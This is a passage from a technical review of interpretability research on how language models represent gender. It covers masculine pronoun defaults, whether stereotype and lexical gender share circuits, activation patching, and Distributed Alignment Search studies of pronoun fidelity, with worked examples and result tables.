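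Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, tested whether gendered forms could be switched in both directions, though in speech translation. When someone says "I am curious" in English, a French translation has to use a masculine or feminine adjective, and the model can use the speaker's voice to choose. Hiding the 5 per cent of the sound that mattered most for this choice changed feminine forms to masculine in over 70 per cent of cases, while changes from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30 per cent. These figures count only cases where the model still produced one of the two forms. Conti and colleagues conjecture that a masculine default explains the gap, which was smaller in models with a different architecture, the Conformer.

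In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Llama 2 and the translation model TowerBase used masculine forms about 85 per cent of the time when the source text contained no clue to a person's gender. TowerInstruct, which was further trained to follow instructions, used feminine forms in about 25 per cent of cases, so the strength of a default can change after the main training. These results are weaker evidence about "he" in English, because masculine forms are often the conventional choice in the target language for a person of unknown gender.

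*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models favoured "male" even when the stereotype was female. Four models had to guess whether the person in an image was male or female. They answered "male" for 88 to 97 per cent of the images of hairdressers, although 92 per cent of US hairdressers are women. They consistently answered "female" only for makeup artists. These results describe the models' answers, and the models might still encode the feminine stereotype internally.

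Results from inside GPT-2 small fit a mixed version of the idea that models treat masculine as the default. Ahmad and colleagues found directions in three attention heads that distinguish "he" prompts from "she" prompts. In these heads, the average reading after feminine prompts is 2.4 to 3.9 times as far from zero as the average after masculine prompts. Setting the readings to zero should therefore affect "she" more than "he". But zero may not be the neutral point, and if the neutral point is halfway between the two averages, the asymmetry disappears.

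Another result often counted as a masculine preference is harder to interpret. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for the neurons that help GPT-2 choose between singular and plural reflexive pronouns by training a mask to find neurons whose combined output separates singular from plural subjects. Removing the neurons identified in layer 6's attention made the model worse at choosing the pronoun, while removing random ones did not. In sentences like "The mechanics thought the pilot hurt", the models were more accurate when the singular option was "himself" than when it was "herself".

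Lepori and colleagues regard the difference as gender bias, but their tests compared "himself" and "herself" only with "themselves", not with each other. The result could mean that "herself" scores lower in general, and it doesn't show what happens to either pronoun without a gender signal.

### A case where stereotype explains more than a default

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch version of BERT from scratch and fitted a linear classifier to the vectors of gendered words. They then applied the classifier to job titles in sentences like "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). They conclude that job titles without a feminine ending default to masculine, even after a feminine subject. Their accuracy figures can be turned into the share of job titles that the classifier read as feminine:

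| Job title without a feminine ending | After a feminine subject | After a masculine subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically masculine | 9% | 7% |
| Stereotypically feminine | 60% | 60% |

The subject of the sentence made almost no difference. Even after "the man", the classifier read 60 per cent of the stereotypically feminine jobs as feminine, whereas most should read as masculine if masculine were simply the default. The job's stereotype explains the results better, though the model may also lean somewhat towards masculine in general, since masculine jobs gave a clearer reading than feminine ones.

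Klein and colleagues also trained classifiers on one coordinate at a time. Many coordinates identified masculine words well, but few identified feminine ones, and Klein and colleagues infer that masculine information is spread across more coordinates. A classifier that learns little from a coordinate and mostly predicts "masculine" would produce the same pattern. None of this shows how the model would fill in a pronoun.

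### Whether "he" is simply more common

*Micro-experiment* speculates that Gemma treats male as the default because men appear more often in its training text. This is compatible with the default hypothesis, since it would explain why a default exists. When a model has no other information, its best prediction is to give each pronoun the probability it has in similar texts. If "he" is four times as common as "she", the constant c in the toy model should be −ln 4, or about −1.39. Mary must then contribute 3.39 in the feminine direction to reach 2, while John must contribute only 0.61 in the masculine direction to reach −2. Frequency alone can therefore produce both of the post's findings, the larger feminine contribution and the one-sided change under suppression.

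In the LSTM's training text, "he" was nearly four times as common as "she". The gap between their output intercepts, 1.66, corresponds to a ratio of about 5.3 to 1, which is fairly close. However, Jumelet and colleagues also found a singular default for verbs, even though the plural verbs in their tests were over five times as common as the singular ones. They conclude that the default doesn't simply follow frequency. But a form like "greet" is also an infinitive, so if they counted word forms, the figure overstates how often the model saw plural subjects.

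A model's preference for masculine can also exceed the masculine share of its training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) measured the preferences of speech translation models independently of the audio they receive. For gendered terms, a transformer's average preference for masculine was between 0.74 and 0.81, depending on the language, while the masculine share of the training data was 0.68 to 0.71. In Conformer models, the preference was only 0.63 to 0.64. The transformer often overrode its preference when the speaker's voice suggested otherwise, so even a strong default doesn't always determine the output.

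### Why a masculine signal is easy to miss

If a model defaults to "he", ablating a gender component can change its feminine pronouns but not its masculine ones. The mixed version of the toy model still chooses "he" for John after the masculine signal is removed, because the constant is enough to keep "he" ahead of "she". A researcher who counts pronouns might therefore conclude that the component carries only feminine information. Redundancy can also hide an ablation's effect, but the toy model has no second copy of the signal.

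If an ablation changes the pronoun in 80 per cent of feminine prompts and none of the masculine ones, averaging over genders gives 40 per cent, which looks like a moderate effect on gender in general. Reporting the logit difference separately for each gender and for a neutral prompt would show both the masculine signal and the default.

An ablation that damages the model's processing of the name, without targeting gender, could also change "she" to "he" by removing the support for "she" and leaving the masculine default. A change from "she" to "he" is therefore weaker evidence that a component is specific to gender than a change from "he" to "she". In the princess example, the model may have produced "his" simply because information about the subject was missing. A stricter test would be to copy the same component's activation from a "princess" run into a "prince" run, where it would have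 to override the default to produce "her".

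## Whether word meaning and stereotype share the same components

A model could use one set of components to write "she" after "the sister", a word that means a female sibling, and another to write "she" after "the nurse", a word linked to women only by stereotype. A developer could then switch off the second set without affecting "sister". If the same components handle both words, an edit that makes the model less likely to write "she" after "the nurse" may also make it less likely to write "she" after "the sister".

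### Effects that pass through one component

Early work looked for the components behind stereotypes without separating them from the components for word meaning. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues borrowed a method from the statistics of cause and effect in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. The drug then has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, changing a word plays the role of the drug, and a component inside the model that of the aspirin.

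Vig and colleagues measured stereotyping as a ratio:

y = P(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / P(stereotypical pronoun)

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, so y was 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and y was 13.1. Three quantities compare such runs:

- The total effect is y for "man" divided by y for "nurse", minus 1. Here it is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
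- The indirect effect keeps "nurse" in the text but gives one component the value it has in the "man" run. If this raised y from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1.
- The direct effect changes the word to "man" but holds the component at its "nurse" value.

Measuring the indirect effect is activation patching with the result expressed on a different scale. The total effect above corresponds to a change in the logit difference ("she" minus "he") from 2.0 to −2.6. The ratio exaggerates large changes. A shift of 2 in the logit difference gives an effect of 6.4 and a shift of 6 gives 402, so a few sentences can dominate an average. For GPT-2 small, the average total effect over 2,873 sentences about professions was 112, compared with 0.12 for the same network with random weights.

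The neurons that Vig and colleagues patched were coordinates of the vector at the profession word, not hidden units of an MLP. The strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This was inevitable for the embeddings, because the prompts differ only in having "nurse" or "man", so copying the whole embedding amounts to changing the word. It is more informative that a tiny fraction of the coordinates had as much effect as all of them together.

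To study attention heads, the researchers used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention weights at the pronoun. Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. But the pronoun is already in these sentences, so these heads help determine whom it refers to and may not be the ones that choose a pronoun.

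Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, searched the same model for heads that affect the pronoun itself. They used three methods on sentences like "The nurse said that": the indirect effect, ACDC, and a method that trains a weight for every head. The trained weights favour heads that change the pronoun a lot and the rest of the output very little. Five heads ranked in the top ten for all three methods. Most of the selected heads were in the last layers, like the late heads in GPT-2's circuit for names. Chintam and colleagues suggest that these heads carry gender from the profession to the end of the sentence. They patched only at the last position, so they could find only heads that write there.

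Both studies replaced "nurse" with "man", which changes both the stereotype and the word meaning. This makes the results hard to interpret, even if the model keeps the two completely separate. Suppose the logit difference is s + l, where s comes only from stereotypes and l only from word meaning. "Nurse" has s = 2 and l = 0, and "man" has s = 0 and l = −2.6.

| Change to the "nurse" run | s | l | Logit difference | Indirect effect |
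|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Copy s from "man" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Copy l from "man" | 2 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 12.5 |

The component for word meaning has the larger effect, and a researcher would count it as a source of gender bias, although it contributes nothing when the model writes "she" after "nurse". Replacing "nurse" with "pilot" and "sister" with "brother" would separate gender in word meaning from gender stereotype.

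### Working backwards from the pronoun

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) compared the information a model uses to predict a pronoun with the information it uses to predict a stereotyped occupation. Their method, observable propagation, starts from the difference between two output logits and uses the model's weights to calculate which direction in an earlier component's input affects that difference. Because it works from the weights, it needs almost no data.

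At the last layer, the relevant direction is d = u_she − u_he, the difference between the output vectors for the two pronouns. Now take an attention head that reads a vector x at the name and writes W · x at the end of the sentence. For a fixed attention weight, its contribution to the logit difference is proportional to

d · (Wx) = (Wᵀd) · x

so the head affects the pronoun according to the name's position along Wᵀd. For example, suppose that a head turns (a, b) into (2b, a), and that d = (2, 1). The contribution is 2 × 2b + a, or a + 4b, so the head reads the direction (1, 4). A name at (3, 1) makes the head write (2, 3), which contributes 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. Reading the name along (1, 4) also gives 3 + 4 = 7.

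Researchers can repeat this step to trace a chain of heads back towards the name. MLPs are not linear, so Dunefsky and Cohan replaced each one with a linear approximation. They calculated the approximation at a point between a masculine and a feminine input where the MLP favours neither pronoun, because the MLP's response may have levelled off at the extremes.

In the 24-layer GPT-Neo-1.3B, three of the four heads with the longest vectors for "she" minus "he" also had the largest effects when the researchers patched them. The fourth, head 18.11, had little effect. Ranking heads by vector length ignores where they attend, so it can overrate a head that rarely attends to the name.

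For occupations, Dunefsky and Cohan used prompts like "My friend [name] is an excellent". They added the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" and subtracted those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". The resulting path and a path for pronouns both began with heads 6.6 and 9.1. When carried back along these paths to the name, the occupation and pronoun directions had a cosine similarity of 0.966, or 0.977 when the paths also included an early MLP. They conclude that the model uses the same features to predict a pronoun and an occupation from a name.

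Some of this similarity could come from the heads themselves, because both directions pass back through the same two matrices. If a matrix stretches one axis tenfold, the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Passing an unrelated pair of words back through heads 6.6 and 9.1 would show how much similarity to expect without a common feature.

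Two other results make a common gender feature more plausible. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, feminine names such as "Rita" and "Catherine" scored highest along the occupation direction, while "husband", "brother" and "son" were among the lowest. The direction therefore responds to lexical gender as well as name gender. The researchers also moved masculine names along this direction by the distance between a masculine and a feminine name. This closed about 30 per cent of the gap in predicted occupations, and doubling the distance closed nearly all of it. The doubled edit was designed to remove a stereotype about occupations, but it also reversed the pronouns. On pronoun prompts, it changed the average logit difference from −5.1 to 4.9, close to the 5.0 for feminine names.

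The doubled edit pushes names beyond their usual range, so it is better evidence that the gender direction can control the model's output than that the model ordinarily uses it. The experiment also tests occupations only as outputs. The model could use one gender direction for Mary when writing either "she" or "nurse", and still represent the word "nurse" differently when it is the subject of a sentence.

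### Separate circuits for "sister" and "nurse"

Veloso and Schütze directly compare subjects that indicate gender through word meaning with those that indicate it through stereotype. In GKnow's prompts, the subject can indicate gender through a pronoun, an explicit word such as "woman", a name, a lexical noun or a stereotype, and the answer can be any of the same five kinds. For example, "Her name is" should lead to "Mary". Pairing each kind of subject with the four other kinds of answer gives 20 sets of prompts. The stereotypes include traits as well as jobs, as in "the nurturing person".

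The circuit search covers only the eight sets whose answer is a pronoun or a word like "female", because the models gave the other expected answers very low probabilities. Even pronouns were often unlikely. Llama-3.1-8B gave "she" an average probability of 0.55 after feminine lexical nouns but only 0.15 after feminine stereotypes. It gave "he" 0.66 after masculine lexical nouns and 0.55 after masculine stereotypes. A circuit for feminine stereotypes therefore describes a weak preference for "she".

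To find the circuits, Veloso and Schütze used EAP-IG, which scores the edge from a component u to a later component v as

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ, for k = 1 to m

Here z and z′ are the embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, and zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on those prompts. L measures the model's performance on the task. The first factor is the change that patching would make to u's output. The second is how sensitive L is to v's input, averaged over m = 5 points between the corrupted prompt and the original.

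Suppose u outputs a single number, 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the sensitivities at the five points are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their average is 0.3, so the score is (1 − 3) × 0.3 = −0.6. Using only the sensitivity at the original prompt, 0.1, would give −0.2. Averaging makes the score less likely to miss an edge when the response happens to be flat at one point.

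For each set of prompts, the researchers built a circuit from the highest-scoring edges and required a faithfulness of at least 0.8. They then tested each circuit on the other sets. The table shows the faithfulness of four circuits when the answer is a pronoun. A value above 1 means the circuit did better than the whole model.

| Subjects used to find the circuit | Llama, lexical nouns | Llama, stereotypes | OLMo, lexical nouns | OLMo, stereotypes |
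|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender words | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Names | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Lexical nouns | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Stereotypes | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

In Llama, the stereotype circuit handles "the sister" almost as well as the circuit for lexical nouns does, but the lexical circuit recovers only 75 per cent of the performance on stereotypes. The two kinds of gender may therefore share a core set of edges, with stereotypes needing some additional ones. Alternatively, the stereotype circuit may just be larger, since larger circuits tend to transfer better whatever their edges do. In OLMo-7B, almost every circuit works on almost every set of pronoun prompts, so its high scores are weak evidence about stereotypes in particular.

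The lexical and stereotype circuits for pronouns share fewer edges than the scores suggest. They have 46 per cent of their combined edges in common in Llama and 42 per cent in OLMo. This is far more than chance, because two random circuits, each with 7 per cent of a model's edges, would share under 4 per cent. In Llama, though, the lexical circuit overlaps more with the circuits for names (57 per cent) and explicit gender words (67 per cent) than with the stereotype circuit.

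Veloso and Schütze report that name circuits transfer worst to other tasks and lexical circuits best, perhaps because the lexical nouns are more varied than the names, of which GKnow has only 20. Averaged over all the other tasks, Llama's name circuits score 0.60, its lexical circuits 0.74 and its stereotype circuits 0.77, so lexical circuits are not clearly the best. In OLMo, the three averages are almost equal, at 0.86, 0.88 and 0.88 respectively.

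### Ablating gender neurons

Veloso and Schütze also estimated how much each MLP neuron contributes to the probability of the expected answer, by raising its activation from 0 to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the estimated effects. They then set to zero the neurons that contributed most when the models had to state the gender of a stereotyped subject. The table shows the average probabilities, in per cent, before and after ablating 50 neurons. The neutral answer is "they" or "person".

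| Model and prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotypical | 67.66, then 47.03 | 28.90, then 23.81 | 3.43, then 29.16 |
| Llama, factual | 91.49, then 79.86 | 7.17, then 12.38 | 1.33, then 7.77 |
| OLMo, stereotypical | 63.66, then 56.26 | 26.62, then 31.11 | 9.72, then 12.63 |
| OLMo, factual | 90.07, then 82.80 | 7.95, then 13.49 | 1.98, then 3.71 |

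Ablating stereotype neurons also made the models worse at factual gender, which Veloso and Schütze take as evidence that stereotypes and factual gender are entangled. Ablating 50 random neurons in Llama had almost no effect. The factual prompts include names and explicit gender words as well as nouns like "sister", so the decline isn't specific to lexical gender.

The ablation seems to have weakened the contrast between masculine and feminine more on factual prompts, where the contrast is correct, than on stereotypical ones. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the expected and opposite answers, which is close to a logit difference, fell by 0.68 on factual prompts and 0.17 on stereotypical ones in Llama, and by 0.61 and 0.28 in OLMo. These figures are rough because they come from average probabilities. Llama's results still look partly selective, because the expected answer lost 21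 percentage points on stereotypical prompts and 12 on factual ones. But on the stereotypical prompts the opposite gender also became less likely, and the neutral answer gained from both.

A benchmark that tests only stereotypes can hide this damage. On the stereotypical prompts alone, the ablation looks successful because it makes the stereotyped answer less likely. The DiFair benchmark separates texts with gender cues from texts without them. On its sentences, the ablation shrank Llama's gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words from 6.5 to 2.2 points where the text gave no cue, but also from 45.6 to 15.3 points where it did.

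Veloso and Schütze also ablated up to 50 neurons in Llama that were important for stereotypes but not for the other gender questions, and the model's preferred answer never changed. We would expect this if stereotypes and the other gender questions share the most influential neurons. It doesn't rule out a separate stereotype signal that is spread over many weaker neurons, or one that other neurons can take over when some are ablated.

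The damage also depends on the type of ablation. In OLMo, setting the 50 neurons to their average reduced the expected answer on factual prompts from 90.07 to 57.53 per cent, a much larger drop than zeroing them caused. In Llama, averaging did less damage than zeroing and left 88.20 per cent.

### Shared gender or a shared way of writing pronouns

A model could use separate components to identify the gender of "sister" and "nurse" but the same late components to write "she". The two circuits would then overlap, and ablating a shared late neuron would harm performance on both kinds of prompt, even though the model had no common representation of gender.

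Veloso and Schütze's results can be used to compare the effect of changing the kind of gender with that of changing the answer. For each pair of circuits, the table shows the percentage of their combined edges that appear in both.

| Circuits compared | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical nouns and stereotypes, both answered with a pronoun | 46 | 42 |
| Lexical nouns and stereotypes, both answered with a word like "female" | 42 | 39 |
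| Lexical nouns, pronoun and "female" answers | 14 | 28 |
| Stereotypes, pronoun and "female" answers | 11 | 23 |

Changing the kind of answer, from a pronoun to a word like "female", alters the circuit more than changing the noun from one gendered by meaning, like "sister", to one gendered by stereotype, like "nurse". The same is true of the 100 most important neurons. In Llama, the two kinds of noun share 70 of these neurons when the answer is a pronoun, but nouns gendered by meaning share only 11 between the two kinds of answer. Much of the overlap between "sister" and "nurse" may therefore come from producing the same kind of answer. Some may also come from the wording of the prompts, since those for "female" are questions like "The gender of the nurse is? Answer:".

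The shared neurons that Veloso and Schütze list are mostly in the last few layers. To see what a neuron does, they compared its output vector with the model's output vectors for words. One neuron in OLMo's last layer contrasts "she", "her" and "woman" with words like "spokesman", so it seems to be about gender. But the three neurons they list for pronouns in Llama contrast "he" with "him" or "his". These neurons probably help choose the grammatical form of a pronoun, which the model must do for any subject in these prompts.

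An ablation in OLMo supports the same conclusion. When the researchers zeroed the five neurons that mattered most for predicting pronouns after stereotyped subjects, the number of personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely next words fell from 308 to 130 across the prompts, while the number of verbs rose from 232 to 344. This suggests that at least some of these neurons raise the probability of personal pronouns in general.

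The choice of corrupted prompts may also have increased the overlap. Veloso and Schütze usually replaced "the sister" and "the nurse" with the same masculine word. Both searches would then find edges that carry that word's gender, as in the toy model with s and l. They replaced names with names of the other gender, which could be one reason that name circuits transfer less well. The shared replacement word can't fully explain the overlap, because in Llama the lexical circuit shares more edges with the name circuit than with the stereotype circuit.

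Lexical and stereotypical gender must overlap to some extent before the final step, so a shared final step doesn't explain everything either. In An and colleagues' experiment, which also included Llama-3.1-8B, a stereotyped occupation shifted the model's representation of a later mention of a name along a direction derived from pairs like "mother" and "father". This shift occurred within the text, before the model had to answer.

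A more direct test would be to find the direction that separates "sister" from "brother" and swap only that component of the activations between "nurse" and "pilot". If swapping it at the noun, in an early or middle layer, also swapped the pronouns, the model would be using the same representation for word meaning and stereotype. If the swap worked only at the last token, the two could share only the components that produce the pronoun.

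### Removing the stereotype and keeping the meaning

Selective editing can still be possible when word meaning and stereotype share components. A head's matrix can carry many directions, so an edit can change one without changing the others. Even overlapping directions can allow some selectivity. Suppose that stereotypes lie along s and word meanings along l, both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Removing s completely erases the stereotype for "nurse", but "sister", at position 1 along l, keeps a position of 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. With a cosine similarity of 0.97, "sister" would keep only 0.06, so the edit would remove nearly all of its gender meaning too.

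Veloso and Schütze cite several methods that try to separate factual gender from stereotype. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) use probing to remove the stereotypical signal while keeping the factual one, and *Dual Debiasing* (2025) has the same aim in language modelling and translation. An older approach edits the vectors for words like "nurse" but not those for words like "sister". This can work even if both kinds of gender lie along exactly the same direction, so successful selective editing would not prove that the model represents the two separately.

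A shared component can also be retrained to respond differently to different words. Chintam and colleagues retrained only the ten heads that each of their methods had selected, using text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares more and less stereotypical sentences, retraining the best set of heads reduced the share of stereotypical choices from 0.58 to 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Retraining ten random heads had no such effect. Retraining the best set reduced stereotypical choices without changing accuracy on a test of gender agreement, which zeroing neurons in Llama and OLMo did not do.

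But the edit was also much weaker. It barely changed the results on WinoBias, a test whose sentences each contain two occupations and a pronoun, and improved the score by only 2.9 per cent on the professions sentences that the researchers had used to find the heads. An edit this weak might leave gender agreement intact even if the same heads handled both agreement and stereotype.

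## Choosing between pronouns when a text mentions two people

If a text mentions only one person, a model can correctly write "she" when "feminine" is represented anywhere in its activations. If the text also mentions someone with a different pronoun, the model has to track which pronoun goes with which person, and it may write the wrong one even when its activations contain the right one.

### The pronoun fidelity task

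Suppose a text describes a technician who thought that "they" had been having a bad day, and then a customer who felt energetic because "she" had slept deeply. The technician then says that ___ had completed the repair. The gap should contain "they". Gautam and colleagues call this task pronoun fidelity, and their story about an accountant and a taxpayer has the same form.

The RUFF dataset contains over 5 million texts about people in 60 occupations, with the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe". Each text introduces one person, continues with up to five sentences about a second person, and ends with a sentence that can only refer to the first person introduced.

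A single sentence about the second person caused the 34-point average drop in models from 2024 and earlier. Decoder-only models, which process each word using only the text before it and include nearly all current chatbots, got worse with each further sentence. With five such sentences, Llama-2-70B chose the right pronoun 37 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. MosaicBERT, an encoder about 500 times smaller, was right 87 per cent of the time.

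Gautam and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by their likely cause. Some repeated the second person's pronoun, while others matched the pronoun the model chose for the occupation when it had no context. Together these explained 74 to 93 per cent of the errors that the researchers could classify. In decoder-only models, the share that repeated the second person's pronoun rose with each added sentence, to just below 85 per cent. But the added sentences also repeat that pronoun, so the rise could reflect repetition as well as recency.

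Training models to reason step by step has reduced the problem without solving it. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) compared six models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further, mainly on worked solutions to problems in maths, coding and logic. Accuracy rose by 31 per cent in relative terms, averaged over six pronoun datasets, two of them from RUFF. Adding a sentence about another person still lowered accuracy.

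Some of the gain came from better instruction-following, since five of the six original models had no instruction training. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, got worse on RUFF's texts about one person. For the Qwen models, ordinary instruction training helped pronoun fidelity more than the reasoning data did.

### Binding, recency and stereotype

The technician example comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which examines the causes of these errors inside models. The researchers studied instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and left out "xe" because models usually split it into several tokens. Adding one sentence about the customer lowered the models' accuracy by 8 to 42 percentage points.

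Trinley and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how a model fills the gap:

- **Binding:** the model stores the occupation together with its stated pronoun and retrieves the pair, which gives "they" for the technician.
- **Recency:** the model repeats the latest pronoun in the story, the customer's "she".
- **Stereotype:** the model uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, typically "he".

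These hypotheses are harder to separate than the example suggests. Each RUFF text begins with the person who reappears in the final sentence, so binding gives the same answer as repeating the first pronoun in the text. Gautam and colleagues mention this shortcut as a limitation of their dataset.

The stereotype hypothesis has a similar difficulty. To find each model's stereotypes, Trinley and colleagues had it fill the gap without context. OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B chose "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse. OLMo-2-7B chose "she" for 55 of them, including firefighter. In these models, the measured "stereotype" is mostly a general preference for one pronoun, like the constant c in the toy model of a masculine default.

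### How Distributed Alignment Search works

To look for each mechanism, Trinley and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). Removing a direction takes information away, but DAS replaces it with information from another text. The text that the model has to complete is called the base, and the text that supplies the replacement is the source. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on both texts and save an activation from the same layer of each run.
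2. Rotate both activations with a matrix R, so that each coordinate now measures position along a new axis.
3. Replace some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back and continue the base run from there.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the pronoun that the hypothesis predicts more likely.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, with (3, 4) for the base and (1, −7) for the source, and R uses the axes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). R rotates these activations to (5, 0) and (−5, 5). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (−5, 0), which rotates back to (−3, −4). Swapping one coordinate this way is the same operation as Fabien's swap along a gender direction, and swapping more coordinates replaces the base's component in a whole subspace with the source's.

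In the original method, the researcher has to choose how many coordinates to swap. Boundless DAS, the version that Trinley and colleagues used, learns the number by giving rotated coordinate i the weight

σ((i − a)/β) · σ((b − i)/β)

A weight of 0 keeps the base's value, and a weight of 1 uses the source's. The boundaries a and b are learned during training, while β shrinks from 50 to 0.1. If a = 0 and b = 10, coordinates 5 and 12 both start with weights of about 0.27. By the end, coordinate 5 has a weight very close to 1, and coordinate 12 has a weight very close to 0.

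The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = pairs in which the swap produces the predicted pronoun / all pairs

Since the models choose between "he", "she" and "they", guessing would score about 0.33.

In one pair from the binding test, the technician is "they" and the customer is "he" in the base, while the technician is "she" in the source. The swap succeeds if the model then completes the base with "she", as it should if the swapped coordinates carry the technician's pronoun. Damage to the activation alone is unlikely to produce this answer, because a model that lost the technician's pronoun would more likely answer "he", which is both the customer's pronoun and the stereotype for technicians.

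However, the source printed in the paper doesn't mention a customer. The researchers label its latest pronoun "he", but the only pronoun in it is "she". If the full dataset also leaves out the customer, a subspace that carries the latest pronoun could also pass the binding test.

### What the searches found

Trinley and colleagues first searched every second layer of six models, using mixed data in which different hypotheses could predict the same pronoun. They then trained DAS again at the best layers on three datasets of 14,400 pairs, each designed to isolate one mechanism. For each mechanism, the table gives the best score from the layer search, then the score on the dataset that isolates it.

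| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78, then 0.75 | 0.78, then 0.80 | 0.74, then 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.78, then 0.79 | 0.78, then 0.89 | 0.60, then 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.94, then 0.75 | 0.64, then 0.84 | 0.67, then 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.62, then 0.76 | 0.72, then 0.78 | 0.76, then 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00, then 0.52 | 1.00, then 0.70 | 0.90, then 0.60 |
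| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74, then 0.93 | 0.76, then 0.87 | 0.84, then 0.95 |

No mechanism scores highest in every model. Gemma's score for binding fell from perfect on the mixed data to 0.52 on the isolating data, so the mixed data probably made the subspace look more specific than it was. Recency has the most consistent results, scoring at least 0.70 in every model on its own dataset.

The stereotype scores are the hardest to interpret. In the printed examples, both texts are about a technician, so the swap can't transfer a different stereotype. It can only produce "he" in the stereotype test by weakening the other signals. In Qwen, the target is always "he", which the model already strongly favours. When the text included one sentence about a second person, Qwen was right 90 per cent of the time if the answer was a form of "he", but only 4 per cent if it was a form of "they".

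Trinley and colleagues take differences between the best layers for binding, stereotype and recency as a first sign that the mechanisms are separate. For OLMo-2-7B, however, their results table lists these layers as 14, 14 and 16, while their text lists them as 8, 0 and 6. In Llama, all three had the same best layer.

A stronger test applied each of the three learned rotations, unchanged, to all three datasets. The recency subspace behaved differently from the other two. In Gemma it scored 0.99 on the recency data but 0.00 on the stereotype data, where the binding and stereotype subspaces scored 0.44 and 0.70. The binding and stereotype subspaces tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. In OLMo-2-13B, for example, their scores never differed by more than 0.05.

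Trinley and colleagues conclude that binding and stereotype overlap. This is plausible because both connect a pronoun to an occupation, and word meaning and stereotype also share neurons. But similar scores are only indirect evidence that two subspaces share directions. In Qwen, the binding subspace came from layer 14 and the stereotype subspace from layer 7, so they can contain some of the same information even though they don't share coordinates.

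The fixed binding subspace also did poorly on the data designed to isolate binding, scoring between 0.30 and 0.56. In every model, at least one of the other two subspaces did better. A subspace that carried the technician's pronoun in general should have done best on this data.

### Weighing the three signals

If several signals are active at once, the answer depends on their relative strength. Trinley and colleagues modelled this with a simple sum. Let g, r and s be the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. The score for pronoun a is then

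score(a) = w_G · [a = g] + w_R(r) · [a = r] + w_S(s) · [a = s]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In the technician example, g is "they", r is "she" and s is "he". If the weights are 0.5 for binding, 1.5 for recency and 1.0 for stereotype, the probabilities are 0.19 for "they", 0.51 for "she" and 0.31 for "he". The customer's pronoun, "she", is the most likely answer even though binding favours the correct pronoun, "they". Raising the binding weight to 2 would make "they" the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.51.

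The researchers fitted these weights separately for ten models. They used the Jensen–Shannon similarity to measure how well the sum predicted each model's probabilities. This similarity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that have no outcomes in common. With all three signals, it ranged from 0.915 to 0.995. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the paper's results.

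| Signals in the sum | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.963 |
| Recency and stereotype | 0.961 |
| Binding and stereotype | 0.947 |
| Binding and recency | 0.943 |
| Stereotype only | 0.938 |
| Recency only | 0.937 |
| Binding only | 0.891 |

Leaving out binding made almost no difference on average, and in OLMo-2-13B it raised the similarity by 0.022. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype. Together with the DAS results, this suggests that a model can contain information about the right pronoun that is able to change its output but has little influence on its usual answer. In OLMo-2-7B, swapping the binding subspace produced the predicted pronoun in 75 per cent of pairs, but the model gave the right pronoun only 46 per cent of the time when the text mentioned a second person.

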